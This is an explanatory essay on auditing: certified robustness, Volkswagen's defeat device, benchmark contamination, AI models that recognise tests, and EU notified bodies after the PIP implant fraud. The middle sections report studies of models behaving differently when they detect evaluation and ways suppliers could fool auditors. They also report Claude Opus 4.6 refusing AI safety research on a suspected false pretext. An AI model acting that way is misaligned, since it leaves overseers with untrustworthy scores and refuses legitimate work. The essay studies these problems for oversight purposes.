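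Nessler and colleagues think a tester could measure how well a chatbot responds to typical first prompts, but not what a persistent user could eventually get out of it. A user who keeps rephrasing a request until the model gives the desired answer is searching for a failure, even with good intentions. TRUSTED AI therefore assesses attacks separately, requiring an analysis of possible attacks and defences and tests with up-to-date attack algorithms. These tests can find weaknesses, but they don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

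### What a mathematical proof can add

For some properties, mathematicians can replace sampling with a proof that covers every input in a defined set, including inputs an attacker might choose. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved such properties for small networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. For example, they proved that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Each network had only 300 neurons and a handful of inputs, such as distance and speed, so the researchers could state the property exactly. Newer tools can handle much larger networks, but they usually prove only how a network responds to small changes to a given input.

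The best-known use of such proofs is certified robustness in image recognition. An attacker can change a photograph of a pig so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network classifies it as an airliner. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a way to rule this out for individual images, called randomised smoothing:

1. The program makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each.
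2. The network classifies every copy, and the most common answer wins.
3. From the winner's share of the votes, a formula gives a radius within which no change to the original image can alter the result.

If s is the standard deviation of the noise and q is a lower limit on the winner's share, the radius is s × Φ⁻¹(q), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. With s = 0.5 and q = 90%, the radius is about 0.64. The formula is proven, but q is estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk that q was too high.

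"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" certified correct answers for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for any change to the image within a radius of 0.5. By 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71% with networks of hundreds of millions of parameters. The method works for large models, but the changes it protects against are tiny. Spread evenly over an ordinary ImageNet image, a change of 0.5 alters each colour value by about a third of one step on a scale of 256. Each certificate also covers only one image, so the 71% figure is an estimate from a sample and may differ for other kinds of photographs.

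A proof establishes only the property written in its specification. The pig's certificate does not cover a rotated photograph, a dirty lens or a different pig, and it would still hold if the network had misclassified the original photograph as an airliner. Nessler and colleagues therefore limit formal verification to the special cases where people can write an explicit specification. For a hiring model that uses a few numerical inputs, an engineer might prove that an extra year of relevant experience never lowers an applicant's score. But nobody can define a good nurse in terms of the words on a CV, so an engineer cannot prove that the model ranks good nurses first.

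## Volkswagen's diesel cars and AI models that recognise a test

Even a large random sample is misleading if the product behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test. Some AI models can also recognise tests, although nobody programmed them to.

### A test that cars could recognise

Before selling a new car model in the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval, a national authority's certificate that a prototype meets the safety and environmental rules. Until 2017, the emissions test was the New European Driving Cycle, in which the car ran on rollers in a laboratory for 20 minutes, following a set pattern of speeds at a controlled temperature and humidity. American regulators used their own laboratory cycle. The fixed conditions allowed any laboratory to repeat these tests and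 compare cars, but they also made the tests easy to recognise.

The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) explains how Volkswagen used software to cheat laboratory emissions tests. The software turned on the system that limits nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm health and the environment, when it detected a test and switched it off outside the laboratory. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

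Manufacturers could also improve their results without software that recognised the test. Some adjusted the brakes, chose favourable tyre pressures or disabled the alternator for the test. Between 2001 and 2016, the official carbon dioxide emissions of new cars in the EU fell by almost 31%, while estimated emissions on the road fell by only 9%.

### Measurements on the road

According to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the work, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) wanted to test American diesel cars to show European legislators that low NOx emissions were feasible. The researchers who exposed Volkswagen were not looking for fraud. The project cost about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

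For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three cars over five Californian routes with portable measuring equipment. The Californian regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The American limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
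| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on hilly roads (about 10 times) |

The road tests started with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones, so cold starts could not explain the difference. Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but were within it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

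Thompson and colleagues named no manufacturer and warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later linked the two worst results to Volkswagen engines. The measurements showed a gap but did not establish its cause. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report, Volkswagen engineers admitted to the Californian regulator that they had used a defeat device. The company later pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and a customs offence, and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

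### Whether Europe's reforms worked

The EU introduced a longer and more varied laboratory cycle in 2017 and added a test on public roads. Manufacturers now have to tell the approval authority how their emission controls behave in different conditions. National authorities must check cars already in circulation, and third parties may run their own tests. The European Commission can test cars itself, withdraw approvals and fine manufacturers.

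The road test made new diesels much cleaner. Cars approved under the two previous standards emitted about 800 and 450 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, against laboratory limits of 180 and 80. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car from 28 brands had met the new standard, which allowed 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road. The limit for all new cars fell to about 114 in 2021. But the test excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C, and the European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might design cars to do well only under test conditions.

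The reforms did less to address cars already sold. ICCT reviewed tests of diesels that predated road testing and found "suspicious" NOx levels, which suggest a defeat device, in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million cars, but the limited data available suggest that the recalls had little effect on NOx emissions.

The new laboratory cycle also gave manufacturers a reason to overstate emissions. The EU planned to set later carbon dioxide targets as percentage cuts from a starting point based on laboratory results, so a higher starting point would make those targets easier to meet. Among 114 newly approved vehicles, declared emissions averaged about 4.5% higher than measured emissions, and in one case were 15% higher. The Commission responded by basing the starting point on measured values instead.

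### Test questions in the training data

An AI benchmark also uses the same test for every model, and developers train models on so much text that the questions may be in it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. A developer may copy the benchmark's files while collecting text from the web, or pick up blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the solutions. Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrases. Some developers deliberately add test questions to the training data to raise their models' scores.

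*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts training on other questions drawn from the same source as the test. Like studying past exam papers, this may teach a real skill, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar work.

The clearest way to measure the effect is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a public benchmark of school mathematics. Some models' accuracy fell by up to eight percentage points on the new problems, while the leading models' accuracy barely changed. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), an audit of several models, found suspicious gains that were widespread but uneven. Two models with similar scores may therefore deserve different degrees of trust.

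Proving that a particular model has seen a particular test is much harder. One method hides a wrong answer from a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Some commercial models could do this, which is difficult to explain unless they had seen the question. But a review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concluded that no detection method works consistently across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. Even successful detection does not show whether the developer trained the model on the question deliberately.

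### Choosing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the arena let a few favoured companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the arena's scale, a chatbot with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

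Some of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring version is luck. If ten identical versions are scored with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. The researchers submitted several versions of their own to the real arena and confirmed that choosing the best result could improve a ranking even when the models were identical.

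The chosen version may also be better at pleasing the arena's voters, which is a real ability but perhaps not one an employer needs. The arena allowed the private tests, so what the companies did was more like adjusting tyre pressures than installing a defeat device. Readers of the ranking still need to know how many versions each company tried.

### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark. Given one random record from a test and one from real use, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.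 The newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors. The study did not examine whether models recognise tests unprompted or act on that recognition.

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. They gave 17 models harmful requests and began each model's reasoning with a statement that this was a test. The share of safe responses rose by 33 percentage points on average, and for QwQ-32B it rose from 9% to 98%. The experiment shows that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but because the researchers supplied the statement, it doesn't show how often this happens in an ordinary test.

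Other studies found much smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on the situation they thought they were in. It cites another in which models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports experiments that altered models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken their recognition of tests. Strengthening this recognition raised the share of harmful tasks that QwQ carried out from 36% to 56%, perhaps because QwQ treated the tasks as having no real consequences. Qwen3's share rose from 20% to 42% when its recognition was weakened, so an ordinary test would have made Qwen3 look safer than it was.

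QwQ therefore became safer in one experiment and more harmful in another, perhaps because a model's behaviour depends on what it takes the test to be for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the exchange as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of boundaries. Because the effect varies, an assessor cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every safety score.

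Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model because the model said too often that it was being tested. Anthropic said it had withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Written on purpose or learned in training

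Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device to pass a test that the cars would otherwise have failed, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Heidari and colleagues compared successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 and found a difference in how the model internally represented test questions and ordinary ones, even before its developers had trained it to follow instructions. The difference became clearer when the developers trained the model on example answers.

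Later training can make models mention tests more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, described experimental models in which the rate of such mentions rose from 1–2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A plausible explanation is that these tasks are graded, so the training rewards models for working out what will earn a good grade.

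None of this shows that a model intends to deceive. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed test recognition in the model, it behaved worse but still at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognition explained part of the model's improvement and that the model did not seem to want to "fool" the evaluator. The company has an interest in that conclusion, although it also published the evidence that casts doubt on its own scores.

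An employer who relies on an inflated score is misled whether or not the developer meant to inflate it, though intent matters when a court decides on a punishment. A developer that knows the score is inflated and still advertises it has also made a deliberate choice. The closest parallel to Volkswagen would be a supplier that recognises an auditor's requests and answers them with a different model from the one its customers use.

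The comparison with cars also makes the AI problem look easier than it is. Anyone with the right equipment can measure NOx on the road, whereas whether a CV-ranking product counts as fair depends on which measure of fairness the auditor chooses.

### What an auditor can detect

An auditor with only query access sends inputs to the product and reads the outputs. Suppose an auditor submits the CVs of 100 men and 100 women, and the model would shortlist 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The gap is 15 percentage points, and the audit allows at most five. A dishonest supplier could pass by changing as few as ten of the 200 answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives a general formula for the minimum number of changes and concludes that a few may be enough to hide unfairness.

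If the supplier controls the auditor's only interface, the auditor cannot detect any manipulation that brings the results within the limit, according to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023). A second source of answers makes detection possible. For example, the auditor could also submit 40 of the 200 CVs through an ordinary customer's account. If the supplier does not know which 40, and the product always gives the same answer to the same CV, the auditor has about a 90% chance of catching at least one of the ten changes.

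Knowledge of the field can serve a similar purpose. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor starts with an idea of the likely answers and looks for results that do not fit. But *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) links the difficulty of an audit to the model's capacity (the range of patterns it can represent) and argues that regulators need more than query access. The table shows what each further kind of access adds.

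| Access | What an auditor can find | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through the supplier's audit interface | Error rates and gaps between groups | Whether customers get the same answers |
| Queries through a customer's account | Differences from the audit answers | Why the answers differ |
| Output probabilities and weights | Signs that the model recognises a test, and whether the version on sale is the one tested | Where the model learned this |
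| Training records | Test questions in the data, and how many versions the supplier tried | Paraphrased questions and missing records |
| Logs of real use | How the product behaves in ordinary work | The correct answers, and anything the supplier did not log |

In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri found that access to a model's output probabilities makes it possible to detect test recognition with 10 to 100 times fewer runs than reading the model's text. Reading the text is also unreliable. Heidari and colleagues found that internal activity in six open models separated test questions from ordinary ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had noticed a test.

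Access to weights can also help an auditor check a model's explanation of its own behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 once refused to help with AI safety research, and the stated reason was that the task would undermine safety evaluations. Anthropic staff suspected that this was a false excuse, so they examined the model's internal activity. They found signs that the model treated the request as harmful, but no worrying signs of concealment. This evidence is useful, though the methods for reading internal activity are imperfect.

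### Remedies and their costs

New questions are the simplest protection against contamination, but experts have to write them for each round of testing, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare. The questions also stay secret only if the company running the model does not keep them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs well-known reasoning tests, declined to use its private questions on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules required the company to keep them. Even secret questions do not prevent test recognition, because a model can recognise the style of a test without having seen the questions.

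Models find it harder to recognise a test built from real use. Anthropic took 9,000 random requests that its own staff had made to its coding tool, ran them again with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. If the check for sabotage were perfect, this result would put the rate below about 1 in 3,000 for similar requests. The result does not cover other customers' work, and suppliers that reuse customers' requests need to protect those customers' privacy. Replayed conversations may also contain clues that they are tests. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, but the original model's style still affected whether the conversation looked real.

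The West Virginia study suggests that independently checking a product in ordinary use can be cheap compared with the harm it exposes, but the European Court of Auditors expected the cost of the new emissions tests to limit how many third parties ran them. An auditor of hiring software could create an employer's account without telling the supplier, much as assessors of medical devices visit factories unannounced. This would catch a supplier that gives auditors special answers, but not a model that recognises invented CVs, because the model would react to them the same way whichever account submitted them.

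Inspecting internals could help with such a model. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add optional labels to the code it wrote during tests but not in ordinary use. When researchers altered its internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did in ordinary use. Removing the model's statements about being tested is not enough. Montoya, Haskins and Adams did this with two similar models in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, and gaps of 7 and 65 percentage points remained between test and ordinary use.

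In both studies, the researchers had created the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for, but an auditor of a commercial model would not. Strong interventions can also damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that some made Qwen3-32B return empty responses. Under the EU AI Act, notified bodies get access to a model's parameters only as a last resort, and an assessor may see no reason to request it if the model has passed all the ordinary tests because it recognised them.

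## Medical devices: notified bodies before and after the PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, deceived its auditors without software by hiding its unapproved silicone whenever an audit was due, and it kept its certificates until 2010. The EU has relied on independent auditors for risky medical devices since the 1990s, so the industry has a long record of what such audits catch, what they miss and what they cost.

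### What a notified body does

EU law sorts devices into four classes by risk. As the European Commission (2025) explains in its latest reform proposal, the class determines whether a manufacturer must involve a notified body before selling the device. For the highest class, which includes breast implants and heart valves, the usual procedure has six parts:

1. **Quality system.** Auditors visit the manufacturer and examine how it designs devices, buys materials, controls production and handles complaints.
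2. **Technical file.** Specialists review the design, the materials, the test results and the risk analysis.
3. **Clinical evidence.** They judge whether studies in patients, or other clinical data, show that the device works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. For some implants, an EU panel of experts also gives an opinion on that judgement.
4. **Certificate.** If the device passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts at most five years.
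5. **Surveillance.** Auditors return at least once a year, and at least once every five years they come unannounced.
6. **Sanctions.** The notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. A national authority assesses the body with experts from the Commission and other member states before designating it, then monitors it every year. Complete reassessments are less frequent. The first had been due after three years, but the Commission proposed five-year intervals to free up everyone's time (Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time*).

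### How PIP deceived its auditors

PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997 to assess its quality system, and later the design of its implants. PIP declared that it filled the implants with a medical-grade gel from the supplier NuSil. Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) reports that PIP filled many of them with much cheaper industrial silicone instead.

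TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its task was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. PIP gave the certifier's auditors a design dossier, production records and manufacturing instructions that all referred to the approved gel. A program that checked those documents against each other would presumably have passed them too.

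TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. Jean-Claude Mas, the company's founder, told police that he usually had about ten days' notice and that his staff hid the paperwork and containers for the unapproved gel.

The fraud came to light because French surgeons noticed that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often. In March 2010, inspectors from the French regulator, AFSSAPS, found silicone at the factory that did not appear in the approved file. The regulator took the implants off the market that month, and TÜV Rheinland suspended the certificates. By then more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. An EU scientific committee later confirmed that the implants ruptured more often than others, though it found no convincing evidence that intact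 ones endangered health.

An auditor could have found the fraud by comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with its implant sales. A company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only ten tonnes of the approved product, the other 20 tonnes came from somewhere else. A French court later thought that such a check might have worked. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019), the quantities of NuSil gel that PIP bought were clearly out of line with the number of implants it sold. Software could make this comparison instantly, but only if an auditor had asked for the invoices.

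### Schmitt and the French judgments

PIP went bankrupt, so its victims sought compensation from its certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

The court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general obligation to carry out unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The court also held that notified bodies act to protect the device's end users (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*), but it left national courts to decide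 whether those users can claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim four months later.

An auditor who checks little will seldom come across evidence of a problem, so this rule's duty to investigate falls mostly on auditors who were already thorough. The rule also leaves open how widely an auditor should look. In 2000, an inspector from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found serious faults in how PIP made its saline implants, and the agency published a warning letter. The letter did not concern the silicone gel, but a certifier that read it would have had a reason to check PIP more closely.

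Over a decade, French courts ruled both for and against TÜV Rheinland. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered it to pay about $3,300 to each of some 1,700 women, a total of $5.6 million. These were only initial payments, pending expert assessments of the full damage, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. Paying the same sum to every woman with PIP implants would have cost the certifier more than $1.3 billion. An appeals court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, and hundreds of women had to pay the money back (Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015)).

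France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that judgment in October 2018. It considered the failure to review PIP's raw-material records a fault. According to Jones Day, TÜV Rheinland had stated that it audited those records. The case went to the Paris Court of Appeal, which, according to TÜV Rheinland, dismissed many claims, including those of all the women who had received their implants before September 2006. In May 2023, 13 years after the fraud was discovered, the Cour de cassation quashed all or part of the judgments of three appeals courts and sent the cases to a court in Lyon.

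In the criminal case, the French courts convicted Mas and recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of his fraud, a finding that became final in 2018 (Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*). TÜV Rheinland cites that finding in its defence, but a certifier can be deceived and also careless, and the civil courts have had to decide whether an auditor doing the job properly would have noticed the fraud.

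### A fictitious hip and a fruit net

Journalists who tested other notified bodies found weaknesses there too, which suggests that PIP was not just an exceptional fraud that got past a sound system. In 2012, Deborah Cohen of the medical journal BMJ and reporters from the Daily Telegraph invented a manufacturer and a metal hip joint with the same kind of design as models already recalled for releasing metal into patients' bodies. A notified body in Slovakia was prepared to approve the joint.

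Two years later, the Dutch television journalist Jet Schouten wrote a file for a mesh to support the pelvic organs. The mesh was actually the kind of net that shops sell mandarins in. Three notified bodies indicated they saw no serious obstacle to certifying it.

Neither product received a certificate, and both investigations ended before any auditor had asked to see a factory. The investigations therefore show how little some notified bodies required in a file, and how eager they were for new customers, more than how often dangerous devices were certified. Manufacturers could also approach several bodies and choose the most accommodating, so a few lax ones were enough to weaken the system.

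### The reforms of 2013 and 2017

The Commission first tightened oversight of the notified bodies. Rules adopted in 2013 required national authorities to assess them jointly with experts from the Commission and other countries. The same week, the Commission recommended that the bodies' auditors visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years and compare the amount of raw material with the number of finished devices. Over the following years, the number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 because some gave up the work or lost their designation.

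The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, made much of this compulsory. The table compares the Regulation with the Court of Justice's interpretation of the previous law in Schmitt.

| Check | Under the 1993 directive | Under the 2017 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visits | Allowed, but no general duty | At least once every five years |
| Testing devices or materials | No general duty | Part of surveillance, including essential materials in the highest class |
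| Comparing purchases with production | No general duty to examine business records | Required for the highest class where appropriate |
| Changing the lead auditor | No fixed limit | As a general rule, after three consecutive years |

The third row of the table describes the check that could have exposed PIP. The regulation also requires stronger clinical evidence, and all notified bodies had to apply for a new designation. Only about 20 had obtained one when the regulation began to apply, and about 50 had by 2025.

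### Safer devices or fewer devices

The new regime soon ran short of assessors. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the regulation and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. In a survey that year, the industry association MedTech Europe found that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, roughly twice as long as before. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's class, to move older devices to the new rules. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes this and other extensions to a lack of capacity at notified bodies.

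Manufacturers complain that the cost and delay of certification drive useful products off the market. Devices that few patients need are the most vulnerable, because companies have few sales from which to recover the cost. Paediatric cardiologists, for example, have warned that they could lose catheters used on newborns with heart defects. Estimates of how many devices have disappeared come mostly from surveys of manufacturers, and it is hard to tell whether a product was withdrawn because of the rules, poor sales or insufficient evidence. The EU's own evaluation nevertheless supports much of the complaint. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, regulatory uncertainty for companies and delays before patients could get devices.

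Notified bodies blame part of the delay on their customers. Their association, Team-NB (2025), reports that manufacturers of high-risk AI systems struggle to provide complete documentation, which leads to extra rounds of review. Notified bodies and manufacturers each have an interest in their own explanation of the delay.

Weak audits can leave patients with implants that rupture, but slow certification can also harm them. A baby with a heart defect may be waiting for a catheter whose maker has left the European market. When the European Parliament debated a revision in 2024, the European Patients Forum warned against "quick fixes", while MedTech Europe welcomed the call for change (Euronews (2024)). Most of the extra checks that PIP prompted, such as unannounced visits and comparing invoices with sales, take little time compared with more than a year of certification, so it should be possible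 to cut much of the delay without dropping them.

### The next revision

The European Commission (2026) found that notified bodies had developed different procedures for setting timelines, and adopted common rules in May 2026. A slide from BSI (2026) lists the maximum number of days for each stage of a first certification: 30 for reviewing the application, 120 for the quality system, 90 for the technical file and 15 for the decision. The total is 255 days if the stages run consecutively, but the clock may stop up to seven times. The rules will take effect in phases between February 2027 and January 2028, according to BSI's *Publication of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977 Revision of Annex VII* (2026).

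In December 2025, the Commission published a broader proposal that would change the law itself. It would make certificates generally open-ended, with periodic reviews according to risk (UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*). Manufacturers would get 30 days to report certain serious incidents, up from 15 (*EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*, from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs). The proposal would also fund stronger oversight of notified bodies. The Commission estimated that it would save about €3.3 billion a year.

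The most important change for AI concerns software. Current rules put most medical software, including most apps that help patients manage their own illness, into classes that require a notified body. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that the proposal would move some software to lower classes that do not require one. The EU AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if device law requires an outside assessment, so an app moved to the lowest class could avoid both notified body review and the Act's high-risk rules.

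On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted on its position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), but the law has not yet changed. The TÜV-Verband believes the committee missed a chance to improve patient safety.

For now, makers of AI devices have to prepare for both laws. The AI Act's requirements are due to apply to them in August 2028, but Team-NB expects that notified bodies may be unable to apply for AI designations until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices, and Team-NB predicts bottlenecks like those of the device reforms.

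### European assessment and American clearance

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. In the EU, a notified body would check whether the product meets the legal requirements, including clinical evidence for its stated purpose. In the United States, the FDA itself would assess it, normally through a clearance procedure called 510(k). The company must show that its software is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and that any technical differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and do not make it less safe or effective. Devices with no suitable predecessor need a different procedure, and those with the highest risk need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

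Urs Muehlematter and colleagues at the University of Zurich counted 222 AI-based devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and early 2020, 92% of them through 510(k). Comparing a new product with an older one saves work when the two are similar. But each new device can become the comparison for the next, and small differences add up along the chain. In a later study, Muehlematter and colleagues traced these chains and found that more than a third of the cleared AI devices originated from devices without AI. Showing equivalence also adds no clinical evidence, even when the older product had little.

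The European route assesses devices more directly, but its findings are harder for outsiders to check. The FDA is a public agency and publishes a summary of most clearances, whereas a European notified body is a private company that shares much of its assessment only with the manufacturer. Researchers therefore know more about how AI devices perform in the United States than in Europe.

### Recalls of AI devices

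Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues searched for recalls of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, and published the results in JAMA Health Forum in 2025. They found 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices, or about 6%. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation.

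Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had more recalls. The researchers suspect that 510(k), which often requires no tests on patients, lets early faults through. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early, but such companies also tend to have more customers, who find more faults. The study shows associations, so it cannot establish that clinical tests would have prevented the recalls.

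A low recall rate is weaker evidence of safety for software than for an implant. A patient with a ruptured implant eventually goes back to a surgeon. If an AI product misses a fracture, the radiologist may miss it too, and nobody connects the patient's continuing pain with the software.

### Updates approved in advance

A manufacturer that retrains its fracture-detection software every few months cannot practically apply for a new clearance each time. US law therefore lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then release updates that follow the plan without a new application. A plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner if the software still finds at least 94% of fractures in a new set of images.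 The company would need a new application to extend the product from wrists to skulls.

The Commission's proposal would introduce similar plans in Europe. According to RAPS, a manufacturer could agree a plan with its notified body and then make specified changes without notifying the body beforehand.

As with the retraining plans that the AI Act allows, automated checks can enforce the limits for every version, but experts have to set those limits carefully. Suppose the original software finds 95% of fractures and the plan allows each version to be one percentage point worse than the last. After six updates, the software could find only 89% without breaking the plan. The plan can prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum detection rate for all versions.

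### Notified bodies that use AI

Notified bodies, faced with long queues and thick files, have started to use AI themselves. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports what three experts said about this at a conference in Lisbon in May. TÜV SÜD has an internal system, IDAS, trained on files that manufacturers volunteered. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD said its real value was in simple tasks, such as checking that a file is complete, that blocks of text are consistent and that a document refers to the right standards. GMED, another notified body, built its online application portal first and is now working out where to add AI. It would prefer to review files without moving them off the manufacturer's systems.

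The law is still based on the assumption that qualified people make the decisions. According to Erik Vollebregt, a lawyer who chaired the discussion, a notified body may use AI only if its own qualified staff approve all findings and it documents which version of the tool it used, validates the tool and keeps the files confidential. Fischer added that staff must base decisions on the manufacturer's documents, not on an AI model's summary. When an audience member asked who would be responsible for an AI error that a notified body had missed, Vollebregt said it would be the person who decided what went into the submission.

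Vollebregt imagined the manufacturer's AI and the notified body's AI dealing with each other directly, approving simple matters and referring difficult ones to people. This could shorten the queue for certification. But if both tools were built on the same language model, the notified body's AI might miss the mistakes the manufacturer's AI had made.

At a RAPS conference in Barcelona in November 2026, one panel said that specialised AI tools could save time and money but had significant limitations and needed subject experts in control (RAPS's *Experts*). Another cautioned against relying too much on AI and urged people in the field to learn more about it (RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*). A third advised users to keep looking for problems throughout a tool's life, even after validating it (RAPS's *AI in regulatory*).

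Overreliance is probably the hardest of these to prevent. A reviewer who has seen the software find every missing page in 50 files may only glance at the next file. Planting errors in the files would show whether reviewers catch fewer with the tool than without it, just as it can show how much an automated grader misses.

Certifiers in other fields are also hesitant to use AI. *AI adoption in conformity assessment*, from the American accreditation body ANAB, cites an industry report which found that certifiers made little use of AI in their core work, partly because accreditors' expectations were unclear. ANAB has since set out how its own assessors may use AI.

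If software takes over the routine checks, notified bodies could spend the saved time in factories and hospitals, where assessors can find things that aren't in the files. But manufacturers choose their notified body, and they would rather have lower fees and faster decisions.

### What AI models lack

The manufacturer of a medical device states its intended use in writing. From a statement such as "Marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays of adults, for review by a doctor", an assessor can work out which patients to test the device on, what counts as an error and who might catch it. The supplier of a CV-ranking product can write a similar statement, but the developer of a general-purpose language model cannot, because customers can use the model for thousands of purposes, including some that nobody has thought of yet. A certificate for such a model can therefore cover particular tests, but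 not fitness for use.

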